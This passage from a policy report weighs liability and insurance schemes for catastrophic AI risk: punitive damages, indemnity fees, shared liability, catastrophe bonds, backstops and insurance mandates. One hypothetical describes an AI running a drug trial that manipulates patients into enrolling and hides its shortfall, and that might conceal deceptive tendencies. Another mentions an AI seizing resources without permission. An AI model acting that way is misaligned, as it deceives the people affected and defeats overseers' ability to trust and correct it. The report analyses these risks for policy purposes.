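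Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold. Construction projects stopped because lenders wouldn't finance buildings without terrorism insurance (Insurance Journal, *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee*, 2026). Congress responded in 2002 with a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers.

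Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well because they had long modelled epidemics, and some solvency rules made them hold capital for one. But insurers that covered business interruption, meaning income lost when a business has to close, had not planned for months of lockdown. Many also believed their policies excluded pandemics, but lost that argument in court.

Trout concludes that insurers do well with risks they recognise, even if the odds are uncertain, and very badly with risks that never occurred to them. He adds that governments and other businesses did not clearly do better. The pandemic shows that an insurer can know about a danger and still miss how it will lead to claims. After September 11, insurers withdrew coverage because they recognised the danger. AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons are already well-known concerns, so insurers are more likely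 to exclude them than to overlook them.

### Crimes, and catastrophes that leave no court

Insurers normally refuse to pay for harm that a policyholder causes on purpose, because paying would encourage it. The Geneva Association expects them to exclude deliberate defamation and deepfake manipulation while covering accidents and negligence. A developer whose carelessness helped a criminal could therefore have a valid claim.

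But crime isn't random. Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can use it repeatedly, and a hostile government could use it on a huge scale. Merck's insurers tried to refuse its claim for the NotPetya cyberattack by calling it an act of war. An appeals court ruled against them in 2023, and they settled in January 2024, one day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. Clearer wording in the policies might have let them refuse. Trout thinks insurers will almost certainly exclude biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure from developers' policies wherever the law allows.

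Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation. That depends on how likely they are, but even a small chance of harm this large can outweigh a great many ordinary accidents. Weil also points out that no one can sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe could still leave the courts unable to function. An insurer might not survive such a catastrophe either.

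### Punitive damages for warning incidents

Weil would make a developer pay when its system causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse. His example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it manipulates people into taking part instead of reporting the shortfall. Some of them fall ill and sue.

Ordinary damages would compensate the patients. But the incident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people, and a more capable system might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more harm. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to make the developer pay for the larger risk it took.

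Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million. The developer could never pay for the catastrophe, but the release also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a warning incident that a court can deal with. For the developer to face an expected cost of $100 million, the court has to award $10 billion if that incident happens.

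This works only if warnings are much more common than catastrophes. In the example there are 1,000 warnings for each catastrophe. If there were only 10, the award would have to be $1 trillion. Weil accepts this limit and says that if warnings are likely to be rare, government may need to approve models before release, as it does with drugs.

A developer with $2 billion in assets couldn't pay even a $10 billion judgment in full. Its expected cost would be only $20 million, a fifth of the expected harm. Insurance might not fill the gap, because some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages on a client's behalf.

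Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for dividing the total among plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm that no court could compensate. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the release. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of such injuries also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

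The award depends heavily on what CT means. Suppose the warning incident injures one group of patients, who are owed $50 million in compensation, and their injuries are typical, so EP equals EA. If CT is the compensable harm expected before the release, it is 1% of that amount, or $500,000. CP ÷ CT is then 100, and the award is $10 billion. But Weil also writes that finding CT is just a matter of estimating the harm the system has actually done, which would make CT $50 million and the award only $100 million. Since the incident had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the developer's expected cost would then be $1 million, far below the expected uninsurable harm, so the scheme needs CT to mean the harm expected before the release.

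A $10 billion punitive award on top of $50 million in compensation is a ratio of 200 to 1, which raises a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages where compensation was $1 million, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all of Weil's award would be for a risk to such people.

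An older decision, *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), gives Weil some support. The Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. A statute containing the formula would also give developers fair notice of the penalty. But Congress can't override the Constitution, and courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while releasing a model may be neither. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) calls Weil's use of punitive damages unprecedented.

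The jury would also have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened. Weil suggests testing the model for each route to catastrophe. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the model could cause a catastrophe that way, and another the chance that it would if it could. If these were 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the combined chance would be 1 in 100,000. An error by a factor of ten in either number would turn what should be a $10 billion award into $1 billion or $100 billion. The jury would also have to judge the risk as it looked at release, ignoring the incident that led to the lawsuit.

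Extinction makes the sums even harder. American regulators typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At that rate, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of over $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of over $80 billion.

Punitive damages might also lead developers to suppress the warning signs rather than reduce the danger. For example, a developer could stop its models from recruiting patients without making them less willing to deceive. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this problem and says it gives special importance to the formula's measure of how closely each injury is linked to catastrophe. Trout suspects that developers would consider spending on good lawyers a safer investment than spending on safety research.

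### A government indemnity with a fee for each training run

Trout proposes instead that the government cover developers' liability for disasters and charge them in advance. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts would estimate the odds in a regular survey. For the model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the fee would be $100 million. If the experts judged that better safeguards had cut the chance to 1 in 200,000, the fee would fall to $50 million.

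The survey would include the developers' own experts, who know the most but have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honesty. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% of the experts say the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100,000, but the group predicted on average that only 25% would say so, the experts who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do, so answering honestly maximizes their expected reward as long as most other people are honest.

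A developer might still lie if a lower fee were worth more than the bonus. To prevent this, the agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee, and make sure that most respondents were independent. Trout would also fine developers for coordinating their answers. The survey also lets a developer's staff report that a method seems dangerous without revealing how it works.

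The survey rewards experts for answering honestly, but they could all still be wrong, and they disagree widely. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of over 2,500 experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. If that 5% were spread evenly over 100 training runs, each would carry a 1 in 2,000 chance, and the fee for a $10 trillion disaster would be $5 billion instead of $100 million.

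The way Trout sets the fee also weakens developers' incentive to take care. He criticises the fees that the government once charged for nuclear indemnities, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its operator no reason to run it more safely. But he recommends basing his own fee on effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. He mentions individualised fees, but his sample survey question describes the model only by its size. Unless the experts also judged each developer's safeguards, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount of compute.

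Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. To set a project's budget, the government would add up the square roots of the private contributions and square the total. If five developers each give $4 million, the square roots (in millions) add up to 10, so the project gets $100 million, of which the government pays $80 million. If one developer gives $20 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula suits research that helps everyone, but five developers could easily agree to back each other's projects and collect the public money. Trout therefore wants rules against collusion, and acknowledges that both the formula and the survey method need more testing.

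Spending the fees on research also leaves no fund for victims, so taxpayers would have to pay for any disaster. The government couldn't pay at all after an extinction, as Trout recognises. For that risk, his scheme is effectively a tax on dangerous training runs.

### Making the other developers pay

Friedman would make frontier developers responsible for one another's unpaid damages. He takes the idea from the state associations that make other insurers pay claims when one goes bankrupt. If a developer caused $300 billion in harm and could pay only $200 billion, the other developers would owe the remaining $100 billion, divided according to how risky each is.

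This would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Developers might agree to outside audits, share safety tools they would otherwise keep to themselves, or set up a mutual insurer that offers better terms to safer members. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so they could cooperate in these ways without fear of prosecution.

One objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals would pay. Friedman answers that rivals would pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money, though he sees a case for stepping in earlier, for instance if the company was close to a major safety breakthrough. He also argues that judgment-proof companies already leave their worst losses to the public. His scheme would shift those losses to companies that understand the technology and can put pressure on each other.

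Shared liability would do less about the largest disasters. If five developers could each pay $200 billion, together they could cover $1 trillion of a $10 trillion disaster. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing that disaster, the developer that releases it has an expected cost of $2 million. Shared liability would add $2 million for each of the other four, bringing the industry's expected cost to $10 million, but the expected harm is $100 million. Each of the other four would also have reason to spend at most $2 million on monitoring, which won't pay for much when a rival guards its secrets.

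Friedman suggests basing the shares on compute, the number of parameters in a company's models, and AI revenue. These mostly measure a developer's size, so they wouldn't reward better safeguards. The scheme also depends on somebody first winning a case against the developer responsible, as Friedman acknowledges.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes selling the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster occurs before the bond ends, some or all of the money pays for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get their money back.

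The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want an additional four to six times that amount for bearing such an uncertain risk. The coupon would therefore be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could pay for $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. The proposal suggests that the total could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

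The bond has to define what counts as a disaster, and the proposal considers three kinds of trigger:

- A court award is accurate, but victims and investors could wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow faster payment. But the event might happen without causing much harm, or a disaster might happen without the event.
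- A total for AI losses across the industry avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

A bond could combine the first two by setting the money aside when the event occurs and releasing it once a court finds the developer liable. Somebody would still have to detect the event, and the developer may control the records that would reveal it.

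The coupon a developer pays would depend on its score on an independent safety index, with safer developers paying less. On $100 million of cover, cutting the coupon from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year. That might pay for some extra testing, but it is only about an hour's revenue for Anthropic at its rate in the first half of 2026. The index doesn't exist yet, though groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, already do some of the work it would need.

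An AI catastrophe would probably also cause technology shares to fall, so investors could lose money on the bond and their shares at once. Hurricanes rarely have this effect, which is a large part of the appeal of ordinary catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset the risk by betting against technology shares. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't trust the trigger for the bond's payout.

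### A federal backstop

The federal terrorism programme requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, but businesses don't have to buy it (InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026)). Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer with losses from an attack first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of insurance. The Treasury then pays 80% of the rest, up to $100 billion a year for the whole programme. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $700 million in terrorism losses would pay the first $200 million and $100 million of the remainder, and the Treasury would pay the other $400 million.

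This has kept terrorism insurance available, but the private market still seems to depend on it. When the programme briefly lapsed at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed took effect automatically. Terrorism cover effectively disappeared from commercial policies nationwide, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from the office of Senator Mike Crapo, who was arguing for an extension at the time. By September 2026 the House and Senate had each passed a seven-year extension, but with different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House passed the Senate's version on December 8 and sent it to the president (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

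The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for its promise to help cover terrorism losses. *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, by the Real Estate Roundtable, a property owners' lobby group, stresses that the government later recovers money it pays out. It recovers the money through surcharges on policyholders in general, so the cost doesn't fall on whoever was careless.

Copying this for AI would subsidise risk. If the insurer in the example covered an AI developer, it would bear only $300 million of a $700 million loss, or 43%. It could charge a correspondingly lower premium, so the developer would save less by taking more care. CSIS notes that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a similar criticism of the terrorism programme and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard.

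CSIS therefore prefers a scheme closer to nuclear law, in which private insurance and then the whole industry pay before the government does. The AIUC report suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. This would make companies pay for all but the largest losses. But if the pool held $20 billion, a $10 trillion disaster would still leave the government to pay almost $9.98 trillion, more than it spends in a year.

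A backstop also needs a definition of the disaster it covers. CSIS notes that nuclear reactors are at known sites, whereas one faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses through millions of different uses. CSIS wants the law to specify the kind of model failure, the size of the losses and the official who certifies the event. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann similarly questions whether the existing terrorism programme, which was designed for physical attacks, and its certification rules could cope with catastrophic cyberterrorism.

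Tran asks why public money should underwrite the risks of a private technology that, unlike vaccines, doesn't clearly provide a public good. The usual answer is that the government would end up helping the victims anyway, so it may as well set terms beforehand. That argument supports charging developers for a guarantee much better than it supports giving them one for free.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but wait for better data on AI losses before setting its terms. It also argues that if the optimists are right, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. Here CSIS overlooks moral hazard. If the promise of a backstop leads developers to take more risks, the public is worse off even in years without a disaster.

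### Which remedy makes developers pay in advance?

The table uses the same model throughout, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm.

| Remedy | What the developer pays before a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | Nothing on release, then $10 billion if a warning incident occurs |
| Trout's indemnity | $100 million for the training run |
| Friedman's shared liability | Nothing, unless developers set up a mutual and pay premiums to it |
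| Catastrophe bond | $10 million to $14 million a year for $100 million of cover |
| Backstop modelled on terrorism insurance | Nothing to the government, and a reduced premium if it buys insurance |
| Backstop modelled on nuclear law | Perhaps $30 million to $50 million a year for $500 million of private cover |

Only Trout's fee makes the developer pay for the full expected harm in advance and with certainty, so it works even if a disaster would bankrupt the developer or leave no courts. If the fee for a training run is $100 million and $30 million of precautions would halve it, the developer saves $20 million by taking them, provided that the experts would notice the difference.

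A developer also pays for a catastrophe bond or private insurance in advance, but the price reflects only the losses that the investors or insurer would bear. Once a disaster is large enough to use up $500 million of cover, further losses don't affect the price. A developer that could limit a $10 trillion disaster to $10 billion would therefore pay the same for either.

Weil's award can also reflect the whole risk, but only if a warning comes first, the developer can pay, and the courts allow it. It relies on much the same guess about the odds as Trout's fee. Trout's survey has an advantage because the agency can correct a bad estimate in the next survey, while a jury decides once. But Trout's scheme needs Congress to create a new charge and an agency to collect it, whereas Weil's could start with a single lawsuit if a judge were willing to try it.

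Trout's fee would also largely replace insurers. Developers would still fund the oversight, but surveyed experts and a government agency would assess the risk, and no insurer would have its own money at stake. Under a backstop modelled on nuclear law, insurers would keep inspecting, but with only $500 million to lose. They would have good reason to check how well a developer protects its model files, because a theft could easily lead to a loss of that size. They would have much less reason to pay for research into a failure that might cause a catastrophe without causing a small accident first.

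## How should an insurance mandate for frontier developers be designed?

A law that only required AI companies to carry liability insurance would probably do little about catastrophes, because developers would buy the cheapest policy that complied and insurers would exclude the worst dangers. A legislature also has to decide who must insure, against which harms, up to what limit, with which insurers, and what happens if nobody will sell the coverage.

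### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares a mandate he thinks would fail with one he thinks could work.

| Design choice | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | A wide variety, including small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for threats the law names, such as biological weapons |
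| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Insurers | Almost any, including captives | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no captives |

Trout expects the broad mandate to attract many insurers from the excess and surplus market, which specialises in unusual risks. They would charge extra for the uncertainty, but would also cut prices to win customers and collect claims data. Most would sell limited cover, wait for claims and adjust. That is a reasonable way to learn about chatbot errors, but not about a disaster that may not happen for decades. Insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if they could. If the law banned those exclusions but kept the $100 million limit, insurers would give catastrophes some attention, though one insider told Trout that the work might just go to someone who is already busy.

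Under the narrow mandate, an insurer could lose $2 billion on a single client, so Trout expects it to model possible accidents and inspect developers before any claims arise. He also wants the law to require insurers to search regularly for new threats, because they handle a risk much better once they have thought of it.

Trout concludes that the broad mandate would do little, if anything, for total welfare. That seems too harsh, since the mandate would help people injured by small companies that couldn't otherwise pay. A legislature could pass both mandates, but it should require a separate policy for each, because a policy's limit usually applies to all of a year's claims combined. If a developer's only policy had a $2 billion limit and a copyright settlement used $1.5 billion of it, $500 million would remain for a catastrophe later that year.

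### Defining the developer and the disaster

The law has to specify which risks the insurance must cover, because insurers are unlikely to offer complete cover on their own. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and found that new AI policies each specialise in particular risks. It concluded that the risk from widespread dependence on a few models needs a market structure beyond ordinary liability insurance.

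A mandate could borrow definitions from *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims can add up the harm from one event or from any 12-month period.

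A catastrophe policy that paid only after a fixed number of deaths would encourage disputes over causation. If the threshold were 100 deaths and a model contributed to 99, the insurer would owe nothing. One more death could make it owe hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would have a strong reason to dispute whether the model caused that death. A policy that covered only damages above a set amount, as with a very large deductible, would avoid this jump.

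Trout's earlier proposal, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also covers events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. Insurers would then have to pay for some of the smaller accidents that come before a disaster, which would give them a reason to study those accidents, but somebody would have to decide how close each one came to causing a catastrophe.

The mandate also has to keep up with new models. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that each policy cover all of a developer's activities for a year, rather than a particular model. The insurer would reassess the developer when it began a new frontier training run, released a model for download, or found that a model had capabilities the insurer had not evaluated. Ordinary updates would not require a new policy. Such a policy could also cover an accident during internal testing,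 which a policy on released products would not cover.

### What would $2 billion of cover cost?

Insurers suggested to Trout that annual premiums would be 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, so $300 million of catastrophe cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He doesn't expect them to sell limits much above $500 million.

These are informal opinions from people Trout doesn't name, and nobody had to offer cover at a stated price. An insurer might quote a high price to discourage a mandate, or a low one to encourage a new market. But the estimates fit the little that is known about actual policies, since OpenAI's reported cover is at most $300 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose many co-authors include staff of the insurer QBE and the broker Aon, likewise says that ordinary insurers can't be expected to supply most of the cover for AI catastrophes.

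At the same rates, $2 billion of coverage would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic earned that much in about two days in the first half of 2026, so the limited supply of coverage is a bigger obstacle than its price.

Insurers have enough money for a mandate of this size. A $2 billion policy for each of five developers would put $10 billion at risk, about 1% of the capital of American property and liability insurers. Insurers are unwilling to risk that money on something they can't yet assess, a problem that a law can help address.

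A $2 billion insurance limit would still be low compared with the possible harm. Trout's earlier proposal would cap a developer's liability, and he doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful. The insurer would pay only 1% of a $200 billion loss.

### Why exclude captives?

Large companies often meet insurance mandates, including those for workers' compensation, through captives, which are insurers they own. A captive has lower overheads than an outside insurer, charges no markup, and lets its parent keep more information private. That privacy is a disadvantage for an AI mandate, because a developer that believed its model was safe could get coverage from its subsidiary on that basis, and nobody outside the company would need to examine the model.

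Trout would also not let a developer comply merely by showing that it had enough assets. An asset rule does nothing about overconfidence or the race to release models.

He predicts that if the law allowed captives, the largest companies would use them and leave smaller developers to find cover in a very thin market. Barring captives would put companies such as Google in the same insurer as their rivals, giving it more premium income to spend on experts. A compromise would be to allow a captive if outside reinsurers bore most of each loss, which would give the reinsurers a reason to inspect.

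### Setting up a mutual

If ordinary insurers wouldn't sell $2 billion of cover, developers could form a mutual insurer. Each member's premium would depend on its risk and how much it trains and deploys. Since a mutual has no outside shareholders, it could return money it didn't need for claims to its members.

The mutual would need capital before it sold its first policy. Suppose five members each bought $2 billion of cover for an annual premium of 8% of the limit. Their premiums would total $800 million a year, so even without claims or expenses the mutual would take two and a half years to collect enough for one full loss. To cover that loss from the first day, it would need $400 million from each member upfront. The mutual could also reserve the right to demand more after an accident, as the nuclear operators' mutual does, but an AI disaster might leave its members unable to pay.

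A mutual with only five members spreads risk poorly. Trout doesn't claim otherwise, and favours it for its effect on safety. Developers might lend it engineers, for example, which would ease the shortage of expertise. But an engineer from one company could then be inspecting a rival's unreleased model, so the mutual would probably need permanent inspectors who kept what they saw confidential.

The mutual's members would elect its board. They could agree to be lenient with each other, and a negligence rule would give them another reason to do so. If the mutual persuaded one member to adopt a better safeguard, the other four could look careless by comparison in future lawsuits. An insurer that covers the whole industry may therefore prefer to leave the standard of care unchanged. This problem is one of Trout's reasons for preferring strict liability.

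A law could require a mutual insurer to hold a high financial rating. This would provide an outside check on its prices, because a rating agency could downgrade it for charging too little. The law could also require a majority of independent directors and make the mutual pass some of its risk to reinsurers that no developer owned.

Members of the mutual might also cooperate so closely that they violate antitrust law. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts the business of insurance from much of federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but it doesn't protect boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a new competitor. It is less clear whether the exemption would protect a rule requiring every member to test a model for three months before release. A customer might argue that what the insurer calls a condition of cover is an agreement among rivals to delay their products.

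Trout thinks the government could encourage a mutual insurer simply by signalling that it won't bring an antitrust case against one. A statute would be safer, since one administration's promise doesn't bind the next or stop private companies from bringing antitrust suits.

### If developers can't agree

Trout's fallback is a joint underwriting association, in which insurers share a risk that they refuse to cover in the ordinary market. States created several in the 1970s to provide malpractice insurance for doctors. Insurance regulators must approve the association, and the law can compel insurers to join. Members typically share losses in proportion to the business they do, so an insurer with 4% of the business would pay $80 million of a $2 billion claim.

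The insurers would run the association under rules the regulator approves, and developers would have no say as owners. Trout expects it to charge higher premiums than a mutual, have worse relations with developers and spend less on prevention. He wants the government to threaten developers with such an association so that they form a mutual instead.

He cites the American nuclear pool as a model, but the insurers in that pool chose how much they would risk. Forcing insurers to cover $2 billion per developer is a much bigger demand. If a single state required this, some insurers might stop doing business there, so a national association would probably need an act of Congress.

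Catastrophe bonds could supply some of the cover, and the money would be safe if an insurer went bankrupt. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and that investors won't buy them until someone has assessed the risk.

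### A proposal with three tiers

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes covering AI losses from three sources. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme losses. He draws on crop insurance, flood reinsurance and medical malpractice as well as nuclear power.

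Trout's narrow mandate leaves everyday losses to the ordinary market and has private insurers or a mutual cover catastrophes up to the limit. Stetler assigns frequent losses to the industry's pool. Under nuclear law, by contrast, operators make shared payments only after an accident has used up the private insurance.

Pooling frequent losses could weaken the incentive to prevent them. Suppose five developers each cause $40 million of routine claims a year and share the $200 million bill equally. A developer that halved its own claims would reduce the bill by $20 million but save only $4 million itself. If it had its own insurer, its premium might eventually drop by nearly $20 million as the insurer saw its claims fall. The pool could preserve the incentive by charging each member according to its own claims record. It would also receive claims from every developer, which could help detect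 new threats early, one of Stetler's aims.

Stetler presents his system as an alternative to rigid regulation and to licensing based on predicted dangers. Its eligibility criteria would change as the technology does. But if developers must have insurance to operate, whoever writes the eligibility criteria decides who may operate. That is close to licensing, and the law would have to provide some way to appeal.

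### Can small developers afford it?

A premium of $120 million or more would put a company with $100 million in revenue out of business. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a developer's activity. A company with a hundredth of the largest developer's activity might then need only $20 million of cover, costing $1.2 million to $2 million a year. But a small company's model could contribute to the same disaster as a large one's. A threshold based on training, like the Future of Life Institute's, would exempt most small companies, though it would apply to more of them as computing gets cheaper.

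Weil answers that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars can afford premiums in proportion to its risks. If a company has to slow down because it can't pay, he says, the system is working. He is right when the premium reflects the danger, but at 6% to 10% of the limit, much of the premium may be a charge for the insurer's uncertainty, which a careful newcomer would pay too. Weil replies that developers can reduce this charge by making their systems easier to evaluate. A mutual would also eventually return part of it.

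### Who insures a model that anyone can download?

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, it can't monitor users or withdraw the model. Someone may remove the safeguards and never be found, but the developer can still be required to carry insurance. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions.

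Ordinary insurance policies are poorly suited to harms that occur years after a model's release. Suppose a company releases a model in 2027, a criminal uses it in an attack in 2030, and the victims sue in 2031. A "claims-made" policy pays only for claims made while it is in force, so a 2027 policy would not cover the lawsuits. An "occurrence" policy pays for incidents during its term, whenever the victims sue, but a 2027 policy would not cover an attack in 2030. If the company had closed in 2029, it might have no policy for 2030 or 2031.

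A mandate could instead require the company to buy five years of cover before release. At 6% to 10% a year, $2 billion of cover would cost $600 million to $1 billion in total. Few companies would pay that to give a model away, so the rule could stop the most capable open releases. Whether that is good depends on how dangerous the model is and how much others would gain from it. Requiring less cover for less capable models would deter fewer useful releases.

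### What if nobody will insure?

If the law required $2 billion of cover and nobody sold it, frontier development would have to stop, which Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory". The legislature should debate a halt openly rather than cause one by accident, even if some people who fear AI catastrophes might welcome one.

A joint underwriting association would guarantee that someone offers cover. But if it had to insure everyone, it would lose its strongest power over a careless developer, the threat to refuse cover. The law should therefore guarantee an offer of insurance to any developer that meets published safety conditions, and let a developer appeal if the association turns it down. The association could then refuse one dangerous company without halting the whole industry. A legislature could also start by requiring $300 million of cover, which insurers might already sell, and raise the requirement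 as a mutual insurer or the association built up capital.

### Would insurers lobby against liability?

Insurers that pay for AI accidents would gain from laws that made it harder to sue over those accidents. Trout responds that plaintiffs' lawyers counterbalance insurers' lawyers within the legal profession, and that courts may award more when a defendant is insured. He also cites a study by Yiling Deng and George Zanjani, which found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had much influence on the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s.

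The study is the best of these replies, but it concerns ordinary insurers. A mutual would be owned by AI companies, which already have reasons to oppose liability, and it would give them a shared organisation for doing so. The law could forbid the mutual from spending premiums on lobbying over liability, but its members could still lobby separately. Higher awards don't remove the problem either, because insurers would then have more to gain from changing the law.

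### Bills so far

The European Parliament called for compulsory AI insurance in 2020. Agence Europe's *European Parliament committee on legal affairs says high risk technologies...* describes a report by Axel Voss, a German member, that would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to take out liability insurance. In October the full Parliament adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

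That resolution was a request for the European Commission to propose a law, and did not itself oblige anyone to insure. It was closer to Trout's broad mandate than his narrow one. It targeted the operators of risky systems, and its draft law capped an operator's liability for deaths and injuries at €2 million, about a thousandth of the cover Trout has in mind. The Commission's AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew, left compulsory insurance for a future review.

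Two American proposals from July 2026 come close to an insurance mandate. The summary of the Future of Life Institute's model bill lists strict liability but no duty to insure. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors. Weil says Congress could add an insurance requirement by amendment. Like other pending bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed it.

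A state could also act first. CSIS notes that Massachusetts began requiring car insurance in 1927, and that every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same.

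## Are insurers better checkers than hired auditors or a public agency?

A legislature that wants frontier developers inspected could rely on insurers, require each developer to hire an auditor, or fund a public agency. Only a government can order a developer to stop, but an insurer stands to lose more money than an auditor or an official if it misjudges the developer. The insurer's loss would still be far smaller than what a catastrophe would cost everyone else.

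### Independent verification organizations

The main alternative to insurers is the independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body that checks whether AI developers meet safety goals. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". The government sets the required outcome, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and licenses several private regulators. Developers must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper tests, and answer to the government for the results.

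In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argues against simply expanding the government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because nobody can yet say when a model has been tested enough, and the best independent work comes from a few small groups that rely on whatever access they can negotiate. She thinks a market for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would draw in money and talent to develop the missing science. She compares an IVO's work to a crash test, but the comparison is a little generous, since a crash test follows a settled procedure and she argues that AI doesn't have one.

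*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version in which a developer that meets a private body's standards would gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse its models. Several such bodies would compete. They would oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly.

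This protection would largely replace insurers. If a certified developer's model helped a criminal attack a hospital, the victims could not sue the developer over the misuse. Its insurer would then face no such claims and have no reason to check for weak safeguards. The offer also appeals only to developers that expect to lose such lawsuits, so few will accept strict oversight in return if courts rarely hold developers liable for misuse.

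### The bills

| Scheme | Who takes part | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | The largest developers must | No protection for developers, but almost complete immunity for IVOs | In committee as of September 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Developers could choose to | Protection from tort suits for developers that met the standards | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Companies may choose to | Certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it | Became law in spring 2026 |

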